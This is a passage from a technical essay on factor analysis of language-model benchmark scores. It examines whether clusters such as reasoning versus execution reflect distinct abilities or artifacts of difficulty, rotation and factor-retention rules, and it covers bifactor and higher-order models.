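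A few months later, *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (Ferguson, 1941) gave a better explanation, which is that the more two questions differ in difficulty, the lower their highest possible correlation. Suppose 90% of people pass one question and 10% pass another. Even if everyone who passes the hard question also passes the easy one, the correlation is only 0.11. Two questions with pass rates of 50% could have a correlation of 1. In a factor analysis, these limits appear as additional factors. Ferguson made the same argument about whole tests and suggested assembling tests of roughly equal difficulty.

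*The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* derived a formula for the covariance between two tests and similarly concluded that tests of unequal difficulty tend to produce a spurious factor. Transforming the variances and covariances can remove this factor.

Other psychologists attributed difficulty factors to the choice of correlation coefficient. In 1944 Wherry and Gaylord recommended tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each pass or fail reflects a continuous, normally distributed ability and estimate how strongly the abilities behind two questions correlate. Later work found that tetrachoric correlations can also produce difficulty factors under some conditions.

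McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, traced the problem to curvature. He considered tests that depend on one ability, *x*, through a curve instead of a straight line. If *x* is standardized and symmetrically distributed, a simple case is

score = *a* + *bx* + *c*(*x*² − 1)

The terms *x* and *x*² − 1 are uncorrelated, so ordinary factor analysis counts them as two factors although both come from the same ability. Scores on an easy test level off as ability rises, which makes *c*, the coefficient of *x*² − 1, negative. Scores on a hard test rise increasingly fast, which makes *c* positive. The loadings on the second factor therefore vary with the difficulty of the tests.

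This let McDonald detect a difficulty factor by comparing each test's average score with its loading on the suspect factor. In data from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test, he found that the loadings were a linear function of the averages and that the factor matched the squared term. Bond's page also quotes a 2000 study of the same test by Van der Ven and Ellis. They factor-analyzed sets of puzzles that should have measured one ability, found two factors, and attributed the second to skewed scores.

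McDonald also warned that a relationship with difficulty doesn't prove that a factor is spurious, because easy and hard tasks may require different abilities. Unlike Bond, he thought Guilford's pitch factors might reflect different abilities. Similarly, GPQA questions are hard partly because they require graduate-level knowledge that no GSM8K question needs, so a relationship between loadings and difficulty would be consistent with either a spurious factor or a separate ability.

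### Straightening the curves

The most direct remedy is to convert each score *s* to its logit, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). If scores follow the S-shaped curve exactly, the conversion turns the curve into a straight line. In the example with four tests, each logit equals the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, so all correlations between tests become 1 and nothing remains after removing the first component.

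Real benchmarks have lower and upper limits other than 0% and 100%. Guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test such as GPQA, and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. *MMGist* found 695 questions that none of its 12 models answered correctly, and manual checks showed that 27.8% of them were defective. If the hard tests in the example have four options, taking logits of the observed scores raises the correlation between easy and hard tests only to 0.96, and the residual correlations are still +1 and −1. The second component is smaller, but the residual correlations don't measure its size. An analyst can subtract the guessing rate and rescale before taking logits, but this fails for a model that scores below the guessing rate, as one version of Mistral 7B did on GPQA.

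Logits also magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an increase from 82 correct answers to 84 raises the logit by 0.05, while an increase from 160 to 162 raises it by 0.71. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so analysts have to replace the score with a slightly lower one. Using 99.9% gives a logit of 6.9, and using 99% gives 4.6. This arbitrary choice could therefore give one saturated test a large effect on a component.

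Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compared raw scores and logits in a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, only 23.3% of which had scores. They hid some known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest errors on both scales. If the S-shaped curve were the only reason for a second factor, one factor should have been enough for the logits. Something else probably separates the models, although guessing and differences in how developers ran the tests could contribute.

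Rank correlations avoid assumptions about the shape of the curve. If one ability determines all scores and there is no noise, every test ranks the models in the same order, however much its curve bends, so all rank correlations in the example are 1. The gap that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in the same category (0.79) and those in different categories (0.68) therefore can't come from curvature alone.

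Saturation still makes ranks unreliable. The two strongest models in the example are only 2.9 percentage points apart on an easy test. If the test has 164 questions, like HumanEval, the standard error of this difference is about 2 points, and chance would reverse the models' order roughly one time in fifteen. On a hard test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, they are 23 points apart and a reversal is very unlikely. The ranks of strong models would therefore differ more between an easy and a hard test than their abilities justify. Tests within one of Epoch AI's categories may also be closer in difficulty than tests from different categories, and the comparison does not control for this.

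### Models of difficulty and slope

Item response models estimate the abilities of the language models together with the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. The analyst then compares actual scores with those predicted by the fitted curves. Item response models also handle noise near 0% and 100% better than logits do. In the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected noise shrinks as scores approach either limit. At an expected score of 98%, its standard deviation is 28% of the value at 50%, so the fit does not treat a small score change near the ceiling as a large change in ability that is no more uncertain than one in the middle of the range.

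This approach still assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls that assumption dubious and notes that, without it, only the order of the models' abilities is meaningful. If easy benchmarks level off more gradually than the model assumes, they will have similar remainders and look like a group. Difficulty estimates for new, hard benchmarks may also be wrong. Ho and colleagues suspect that theirs are too high, because few models have done well on these tests yet. Remainders from an item response model can also be negatively biased, because ability is estimated from the same scores.

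A note appended to Bond's article recommends using simulated data as a baseline. This is much like Green's method, but the data come from a one-ability model with curved scores instead of a straight-line factor model. For Krakauer's clusters, the simulation would show how often 19 models and five tests produce residual correlations as large as his when there is only one ability. The result would depend on the assumed curve, so the analyst should repeat the simulation with several curves.

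Results for individual questions contain more information about difficulty than benchmark averages do. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) argue that only question-level results cleanly separate ability from difficulty. In a test of whether models call software functions correctly, the second component accounted for 26% of the variance when they used category scores but only 5% when they used individual questions. Before the analysis, they subtracted each question's average pass rate, which removes differences in average difficulty but not Ferguson's limit on the correlations. They acknowledge that pass-or-fail scoring inflates their estimates, and correcting for it with tetrachoric correlations roughly halves the number of dimensions they find.

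### Hard coding and easy science

Krakauer's five benchmarks include no hard coding test and no easy science test. Adding both would help show whether the clusters reflect different abilities or differences in difficulty. If coding and science draw on different abilities, the hard coding test should cluster with HumanEval and the easy science test with GPQA. If difficulty is responsible, the hard coding test should cluster with MATH and GPQA, and the easy science test with GSM8K and HumanEval.

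The choice of coding test matters. Competition programming often requires inventing an algorithm, so Krakauer could reasonably count it as reasoning, and it would then group with MATH under both explanations. A long but routine task, such as tracing a program through hundreds of simple steps, would test his execution cluster better. Splitting MATH by its difficulty labels would be even simpler. If its easiest problems group with GSM8K and its hardest with GPQA, difficulty is probably the reason, since the subject and format are the same.

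Several tests in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) would suit such comparisons, including HumanEval and USACO (307 programming competition problems), and versions of a logic puzzle with three, five and seven objects. Matching average difficulty is not enough, because benchmarks also differ in slope, or how steeply scores rise with ability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but over the same ten-point increase in ability on Epoch AI's scale, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

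The second factor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found comes close to separating easy tests from hard ones. They interpret it as a difference between domains, with coding and long-document tests at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. The coding tests include MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. The opposite end includes AIME 2026, a recent mathematics competition, and CyberGym, which tests work on software vulnerabilities. CyberGym is grouped with hard mathematics instead of the other software tests, as it would be if difficulty mattered more than content.

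The models show a similar pattern. The five at the coding end are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all of intermediate strength for this sample. At the other end are four small models and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest. Neither this factor nor the arch in the six-model example orders models by strength, so the lack of such an order, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos take as support for their interpretation, is also consistent with an arch. The pattern is only suggestive, because four of the five models at the coding end come from Anthropic, whose training choices could also explain it, and because the analysis used predicted scores for most of the matrix.

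Some differences between models remain after adjusting for difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted a difficulty and a slope to each of 38 benchmarks, then examined the benchmarks where their statistical model predicted scores poorly. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single ability with different difficulties and slopes would not produce this reversal, although Ho and colleagues call it only weak evidence of specialization. Coding would form a group only if the same models also exceeded their predicted scores on other coding tests, both easy and hard.

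## Groups found in larger collections of models

Most other researchers who have looked for groups of benchmarks used more models than Krakauer's 19, with samples ranging from 29 to 5,055, and they report between one and eight factors. Their studies are exploratory, meaning that the correlations determine which tests belong together and the researchers name the groups afterwards. None includes all five of Krakauer's benchmarks, so each can check only part of his division: the link between MATH and GPQA, the link between GSM8K and HumanEval, or the isolation of MMLU.

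### Mathematics and coding in the early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a test suite from Stanford University. The models date from 2020 to January 2023 and include GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, compared with about 0.87 among Krakauer's five benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors and allowed them to correlate.

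They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension covers answering questions about a passage, summarizing news articles and judging whether a film review is positive. Language modeling covers predicting the next piece of text, for example in tweets. The math benchmarks GSM8K (0.96) and MATH (0.86) load heavily on the reasoning factor, along with two pattern-matching tasks. So do TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

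A reasoning group therefore appears, but it includes both GSM8K and MATH, which Krakauer puts in opposite clusters. The two tests correlate at 0.96 in these data. An execution group like his could not have appeared, because none of the 27 tasks involves programming. There is no knowledge group either. MMLU loads on both reasoning (0.64) and comprehension (0.45). Burnell and colleagues labeled three other tasks as tests of domain knowledge. One loads on reasoning and two load on comprehension, including WikiFact, a test of factual recall.

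The three factors explain 82% of the variance, but the statistical model fits poorly. Its comparative fit index is 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that assigns each task to a single factor. It produced nearly the same groups, though from the same 29 models.

A bigger problem is that one or two models supply most of the variance in two of the factors, according to the published factor scores. Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning, in units of roughly one standard deviation, and together supply 78% of that factor's variance. Another 23 models score between −0.60 and −0.01, as would be expected if most models of the time were near the bottom of the scale on these tests. The reasoning factor may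 mostly reflect the gap between OpenAI's two best models and everyone else's. On the language modeling factor, a single small model, text-ada-001, supplies 56% of the variance.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a larger and more varied sample of 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA, a science test (ARC-C) and three tests of common sense (HellaSwag, Winogrande and the multilingual XWinograd). Most scores came from public leaderboards that use the same testing method for every model, so they should be more comparable than Krakauer's.

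In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the first principal component captures nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together capture about 97%. These shares are not directly comparable with Krakauer's because they did not standardize the scores, so tests with a wide range of scores, such as HellaSwag, have more influence.

The second component emphasizes mathematics and coding, and Ruan and colleagues call it reasoning. The third mainly reflects programming. This conflicts with Krakauer's interpretation, because HumanEval counts towards reasoning in the second component and partly separates from mathematics in the third. But GSM8K is the only mathematics test, so the second component groups it with HumanEval, as Krakauer's execution cluster does. These two tests look routine when compared with MATH and GPQA, as in Krakauer's analysis, but look like reasoning when compared with tests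 of common sense.

GSM8K and HumanEval could group together in both studies because they are similarly difficult. Ruan and colleagues show that HellaSwag and Winogrande stop separating the large models, while GSM8K does little to separate the weak ones. Many of the weaker models also score at or near zero on HumanEval. GSM8K and HumanEval are the hard tests in this sample, but the easy ones in Krakauer's.

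### From eight factors to one

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, with three differently worded prompts for each task. All the models were trained to follow instructions, and most were small. The tasks included all of Krakauer's benchmarks except HumanEval, and none involved coding.

They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that estimates shared variance by repetition. The analyst starts with a guess at how much variance each test shares with the others and puts these values on the diagonal of the correlation matrix in place of the ones. Extracting factors from this matrix gives loadings, and the sum of a test's squared loadings is a new estimate of its shared variance. The analyst puts the new estimates on the diagonal and repeats the process until they stop changing. Maimon and colleagues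 kept eight factors:

| Factor | Some of the tests that load on it |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Paraphrase detection (0.86), film reviews (0.83), HellaSwag (0.79) |
| Entailment and bias | Whether one sentence follows from another (0.89), BBQ (0.73), MMLU (0.64) |
| Reading and summarizing documents | Questions in a conversation about a text (0.88), news summaries (0.86) |
| Truthful instruction-following | TruthfulQA, with written answers |
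| Specialist question answering | BoolQ (0.84), medical exams (0.80), law (0.50), GSM8K (0.46) |
| Social and ethical judgment | Toxic comments (0.38), MMLU (0.33) |
| Precision | Faithful summaries (0.78), MATH (0.49), GSM8K (0.39) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA (0.68), synthetic reasoning problems (0.42), trivia (0.42) |

MATH and GPQA load most strongly on different factors, unlike in Krakauer's study. MATH shares the precision factor with GSM8K, but that factor accounts for only 24% of the variance in MATH and 15% in GSM8K. Specialist question answering comes closest to a knowledge group, but its leading test, BoolQ, supplies a passage that contains the answer, and MMLU loads mainly elsewhere. MMLU has the most unique variance of the 44 tasks, at 38%. That fits Krakauer's view of it as separate from the other tests, although the remaining 62% of its variance is shared with other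 tasks.

Some of the factor names are doubtful. The top scorer on the graduate-level reasoning factor is Pythia-Chat-7B, a chat model of about seven billion parameters. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, the Pythia base model of that size answers 26% of MMLU questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Such a model is unlikely to lead in graduate-level science, so the factor probably measures something else. The entailment factor, on which MMLU loads most strongly, correlates at −0.81 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to cautious, rigid answers that people dislike. Alternatively, some scores may depend on whether a model follows the answer format, since the researchers accepted models that gave valid answers to as few as half of the trial questions.

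Several loadings are negative. On the social judgment factor, for example, MMLU loads at 0.33 and a news summarization test at −0.34. Maimon and colleagues interpret the sign as a difference in emphasis, which does not show whether a model is better or worse overall. The arithmetic supports this interpretation, because the two loadings contribute 0.33 × −0.34, or −0.11, to the correlation between the tests, and the other seven factors can easily make the total positive. But they also state that models that do well on one group of tasks often do worse on another. The loadings alone don't establish that, just as negative residual correlations don't establish Krakauer's trade-offs.

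Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed far more models and found a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. Their paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, introduces NeuroCognition, a set of tests adapted from clinical psychology. To show what existing benchmarks measure, they also analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten existing benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. This second analysis produced the single factor. Like Maimon and colleagues, they used principal axis factoring, but they chose the number of factors by parallel analysis.

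| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
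| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Customer service with software tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.768 |

GPQA Diamond and two programming tests have the highest loadings, so science and code both correlate strongly with the general factor. MMLU-Pro ranks eighth, whereas MMLU had the highest loading in Krakauer's analysis. But a one-factor solution cannot show a group factor, and Haznitrama and colleagues publish the loadings without the residual correlations. Under the one-factor model, LiveCodeBench and SciCode should correlate at 0.85, the product of their loadings (0.926 × 0.922). A higher actual correlation would suggest a coding group within this sample.

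### A question-level analysis of 5,055 models

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, analyzed individual questions. In a demonstration of a new statistical method, they used 858 questions from Metabench, a condensed collection drawn from six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. All 5,055 models had answered every question. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is

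1 / (1 + exp(−(*ζ* + *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + *x*₃*y*₃)))

where *ζ* is how easy the question is, the *x* values are the model's scores on three factors, and the *y* values are the question's loadings on those factors.

The formula gives each question its own easiness and uses an S-shaped curve, so a difference in difficulty is much less likely to appear as a separate factor than in an analysis of raw scores. Some risk remains because the formula does not account for guessing, and WinoGrande questions have only two options.

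GSM8K questions load most strongly on one factor, which Huang and Gu call "quantitative reasoning". HellaSwag and WinoGrande define a second, "procedural commonsense", and TruthfulQA defines a third, "misconception resistance". "Procedural" here refers to everyday events, so the second factor is not an execution group like Krakauer's. MMLU and ARC do not define a factor, so there is no knowledge group. Krakauer's reasoning cluster could not appear because the collection includes neither MATH nor GPQA.

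Two of the three factors each correspond to a single benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ability from that of answer format. GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks that requires a written solution instead of a multiple-choice answer. Maimon and colleagues also noticed that most of their factors consisted mainly of either classification tasks or tasks with written answers.

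Metabench also has fewer independent models than its total count, because it takes its data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are modified versions of the same base models. Including thousands of models doesn't make each model's scores precise either, since precision depends on the number of questions. Huang and Gu calculated a range for every model's rank on each factor. For the five top-scoring models on each factor, every range includes first place, and many span dozens or even hundreds of places.

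### Rules for keeping factors

The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for when to stop extracting them. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this shape, because 44 unrelated tests and 60 models would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4 by chance, according to Braeken and van Assen's formula. The 85% requirement does not distinguish signal from noise either. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, where one factor explains 75% of the variance, meeting it would take at least one more factor.

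Maimon and colleagues support their choice of eight factors with stability checks. They removed 30% of the models at random, refitted the factors and measured the angle between the old and new solutions, which stayed below 14 degrees. Dropping one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the additional factors were redundant. The solution therefore describes these 60 models consistently, but random removal usually leaves other models from the same family in the sample. A harder test was to fit the factors to 48 earlier models and reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The mean error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones.

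Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs each solution's fit against its number of parameters to find the point where further factors bring little improvement. The result was three factors. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor using parallel analysis, possibly because of the shadowing that affected Krakauer's test. Their loadings imply a first eigenvalue of at least 7.7 out of 10, which leaves at most 2.3 for the other nine components. If they compared ordinary eigenvalues, as Krakauer did, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of roughly 1.3 to pass, more than half of what was left. Parallel analysis could therefore miss a real coding group of two or three tests.

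A more practical criterion is how well the components predict performance. Ruan and colleagues fitted their components to weaker models and used them to forecast how stronger models would do on other tasks, such as arithmetic or acting as software agents. They tried one to four components, and three gave the most reliable forecasts overall. Components that were only noise would not improve the forecasts, so this result is better evidence for dimensions beyond the general factor than a share of variance is, though it doesn't show that "reasoning" and "programming" are the right names for them.

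Huang and Gu chose three factors because that structure remained stable and interpretable across random splits of the data. Preferring interpretable factors is understandable, but it favors solutions that match the researchers' expectations.

### How rotation spreads out a general factor

After choosing the number of factors, most analysts rotate them. Each test can be plotted as a point, with the factors as axes and the test's loadings as its coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the points, so the new loadings imply the same correlations between tests as the old ones. Analysts therefore cannot tell from the data which rotation is correct.

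Maimon and colleagues used varimax, the most common rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, as did Huang and Gu. Varimax rotates the axes to make the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, so that some tests load highly and others barely at all. A general factor has similar loadings on every test, so when there are two or more factors, varimax tends to divide the general factor among them.

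Krakauer's first two components show the effect. The table gives his loadings on the correlation scale and treats the nearly equal loadings on the first component as equal. Varimax rotates the axes by about 45 degrees, so a test's new loadings are the sum and difference of its old ones, each divided by √2. The rotated values are new calculations from his published figures.

| Benchmark | First component | Second component | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
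|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.95 | +0.36 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.95 | +0.02 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MATH | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.95 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Rotation changes how the variance is split between the two factors, but the implied correlation between GSM8K and GPQA stays at about 0.8. Before rotation, one component captures 90% of the variance and the other 6.6%. Afterwards, each factor captures about 48%, so the general factor seems to have disappeared, and execution and reasoning look like two equally important abilities.

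The negative loadings have also disappeared, so the rotated columns show no sign of a trade-off. MMLU, which had looked isolated, now appears to draw on both abilities about equally, much as it did in the study by Burnell and colleagues. A benchmark halfway between two groups can therefore be described as either "isolated" or "mixed".

Other standard rotations give different results. Quartimax, which Maimon and colleagues mention as an alternative, rotates the factors so that each test loads on as few of them as possible, by maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings. For the five benchmarks, this sum is 4.1 before rotation and 2.9 after varimax, so quartimax would leave the general factor in place.

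Oblique rotation lets factors correlate, and the general factor reappears in those correlations. If each of Krakauer's pairs had an axis through its middle, the two factors would correlate at about 0.84. Burnell and colleagues used an oblique rotation and found that reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension and 0.22 with language modeling. They do not report a general factor. However, the average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must capture at least 58% of the variance.

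Rotation may also explain a result that Maimon and colleagues present as an advantage of factor analysis over principal components. For 13 models with Chatbot Arena ratings, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average of the principal components. If varimax has spread general ability over all eight factors, averaging them recovers it. In unrotated components, general ability is almost entirely in the first, and averaging dilutes it with seven contrasts whose signs are arbitrary. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

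Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorization, which does not allow negative loadings. It produced components that they interpret as reasoning and language understanding, instead of one general component and contrasts between tests. Researchers do not have to choose between these two descriptions if they fit a model that estimates a general factor and group factors together, as Ilić and Gignac did.

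### Different tests and models produce different groups

Burnell and colleagues found a separate language modeling factor because four of their tasks measured text prediction, which none of the other studies tested. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten demanding benchmarks of the kind that developers advertise, so there was much less opportunity for groups to form. The loadings of these benchmarks imply an average correlation of about 0.75.

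The same paper suggests that other tests could have changed the result. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices and found a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be well above 0.5, but several visual tests like this one might have formed a second factor.

The choice of models matters just as much. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with language modeling and +0.44 with reasoning. A sample of only base models would not contain this contrast. Similarly, the programming component that Ruan and colleagues found may depend on the four model families in their sample trained largely on code. CodeLlama 34B solves 48% of HumanEval problems and answers 55% of MMLU questions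 correctly, while Llama 2 70B, a general model, scores 30% and 70%. Without the code-trained models, coding scores might have followed the general factor more closely.

Analyzing questions instead of whole benchmarks also increases the number of groups. In a benchmark-level table, GSM8K is one column, and anything that only GSM8K tests is part of its unique variance. Huang and Gu had a separate column for each of 237 GSM8K questions. Anything those questions have in common, such as multistep arithmetic or the answer format, is then shared variance and can form a factor. Huang and Gu's quantitative reasoning and misconception resistance factors could therefore be variance that would be unique to GSM8K and TruthfulQA in a benchmark-level analysis.

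### Groups that recur

The general factor is the most consistent result, even where rotation hides it. Reading and summarizing form a group in both studies that included several such tests. Evidence for Krakauer's two clusters is weaker. Only Maimon and colleagues could check the link between MATH and GPQA, and they did not find it. One study partly replicated the pairing of GSM8K with HumanEval, but difficulty may again be the cause.

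| Group | Studies that found it | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with MATH | Burnell and colleagues; weakly, Maimon and colleagues | Opposite clusters in Krakauer's study |
| GSM8K with HumanEval | Krakauer; Ruan and colleagues, who call it reasoning | No other study included both |
| Reading and summarizing | Burnell and colleagues; Maimon and colleagues | Not tested as a group |
| TruthfulQA on a factor of its own | Huang and Gu; partly, Maimon and colleagues | Part of reasoning for Burnell and colleagues |
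| MATH with GPQA | Krakauer, mainly in his earlier period | Different factors for Maimon and colleagues |
| Programming alone | Ruan and colleagues | Close to the general factor for Haznitrama and colleagues |
| Specialist knowledge | Maimon and colleagues, without MMLU | Knowledge tests divided between two factors for Burnell and colleagues |
| Common sense | Huang and Gu | HellaSwag part of comprehension for Burnell and colleagues |
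| Text prediction | Burnell and colleagues | Not tested |
| Entailment and bias; social judgment | Maimon and colleagues | BBQ part of reasoning for Burnell and colleagues |

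## Models that estimate general and group factors together

Many of the groups described so far depend on an extra step. Krakauer subtracted a first component before looking for clusters in the remainders, and Maimon and colleagues rotated their factors after extracting them, which spread general ability over all eight. A bifactor model needs neither step because it estimates the general and group factors together.

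### The bifactor equation

The model describes each standardized score as

*z* = λ*g* + γ*s* + *u*

This model adds the term γ*s* to the one-factor equation, where *s* is the language model's level on the benchmark's group factor and γ is the benchmark's group loading. The general loading is still λ. A benchmark that belongs to no group doesn't have the added term. In the standard version all the factors are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two benchmarks from different groups is the product of their general loadings. If the benchmarks are from the same group, the product of their group loadings is added to this.

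In the invented matrix, the general factor can contribute 0.65 to every correlation, and the group factors can add 0.25 within each pair. Every test then has a general loading of 0.81 and a group loading of 0.5. Removing the general factor leaves residual correlations of +0.71 within pairs and zero between them, whereas subtracting the first component made the values between pairs negative.

The zero correlation between the group factors is an assumption. Suppose they instead correlate at −0.5, so that models strong in one group tend to be weak in the other. A general contribution of 0.73 and a group contribution of 0.17 then predict the same test correlations, 0.73 + 0.17 = 0.90 within pairs and 0.73 − 0.08 = 0.65 between them. If the group factors correlate at +0.5, a general contribution of 0.40 and a group contribution of 0.50 also predict these correlations. The correlations among these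 four tests therefore can't show whether the groups trade off, support each other or are unrelated. To establish a trade-off, Krakauer would need other evidence, such as a training change that raises one group of scores and lowers the other.

### A general factor that acts through the groups

In a higher-order model, the general factor affects group abilities, and only those abilities affect the scores:

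*z* = β*f* + *u*

*f* = θ*g* + *d*

Here *f* is the group ability and *d* is the part of it that general ability does not explain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*z* = βθ*g* + β*d* + *u*

This equation resembles the bifactor equation, except that β appears in both of the first two terms. If the general factor has twice as much influence as the group-specific part on one coding test, the same must be true of every coding test. A bifactor model doesn't have this restriction, so competition programming could depend mostly on general ability and routine coding mostly on the group factor.

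The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model. It is closer to Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities, in which general ability sits above the broad abilities.

### Why two benchmarks are too few for a group

A model's parameters are identified if only one set of values could have produced the correlations. When a group has only two benchmarks, their group loadings are not identified, even if their general loadings are known. The only information about the group loadings is the amount by which the two benchmarks' correlation exceeds the product of their general loadings. Group loadings of 0.4 and 0.3 would explain an excess of 0.12 exactly as well as loadings of 0.6 and 0.2.

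A third benchmark in the group makes it possible to calculate each group loading. If the three excess correlations are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, the square of the first group loading is 0.20 × 0.15 / 0.12 = 0.25, so the loadings are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

*Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover both the groups and the loadings from the correlations. The conditions include having at least one group of three or more tests and a second of at least two. Krakauer's clusters do not meet them because each has only two benchmarks. An analyst could set the two group loadings in each cluster equal, but could not test that assumption with the scores.

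MMLU, labeled an "isolated benchmark", fixes the scale of the general loadings because it belongs to neither pair. With only the two pairs, even the general loadings would be undetermined, because raising them in one pair and lowering them proportionally in the other would leave the correlations between pairs unchanged.

Krakauer's published loadings and residual correlations imply that MMLU correlates at about 0.90 with each of the other four tests, while the four correlations between clusters average about 0.81. Treating the four tests as alike, the square of MMLU's general loading is

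0.90 × 0.90 / 0.81 = 1.0

The bifactor model thus makes MMLU an almost perfect measure of the general factor, leaving no room for a group factor or even measurement error. Measurement error can't be zero, so the true loading must be somewhat lower, but 19 models are too few to estimate by how much. The other four tests have general loadings of about 0.90, so the general factor alone would produce correlations of about 0.81 between them. The correlations within the clusters are about 0.95. The excess of 0.14 implies group loadings of roughly 0.37 if both tests in a pair have the same group loading.

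All of these loadings are positive, so the data that produced a residual correlation of −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are compatible with two modest, unrelated group factors. The estimate also fits Krakauer's explanation that MMLU is isolated because its general loading is high. But this reading assumes that MMLU belongs to no group, and differences in difficulty could produce the same correlations.

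The loadings can also be used to calculate the general factor's share of the variance the tests have in common. This share is the sum of the squared general loadings divided by the sum of all squared loadings, general and group. For Krakauer's five tests it is about 88%. This figure is not comparable with the 90% of total variance that his first component captures, because it excludes unique variance.

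### Knowledge and reading in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, an early application to language models, Ilić and Gignac tested a structure taken from human psychology. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates. For their strictest sample, they treated models with similar names and the same number of parameters as copies, which left 591 models. Two larger samples gave very similar results.

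They expected a higher-order model with four group abilities, each measured by three tests:

| Expected ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag, GSM8K, elementary mathematics questions from MMLU |
| Domain knowledge | MMLU questions on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts |
| Reading and writing | MMLU questions on European and US history, WinoGrande |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three sets of MMLU mathematics questions |

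The model failed because it estimated negative residual variances for two of the group abilities, which is impossible. The correlations may explain why the tests did not form the expected groups. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a supposed reading test, but only at 0.58 with GSM8K and 0.45 with the other reasoning test. The knowledge and history tests correlate at 0.94 to 0.96, so they hardly differ as measures of these models.

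Ilić and Gignac then explored the data and settled on a bifactor model with one group factor for knowledge and reading combined. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explain, including the two history tests, which correlate at 0.97. The model's comparative fit index (CFI) is 0.984, where 1 is a perfect score. A measure of misfit is 0.089, slightly above their limit of 0.08. Because they chose this model after seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

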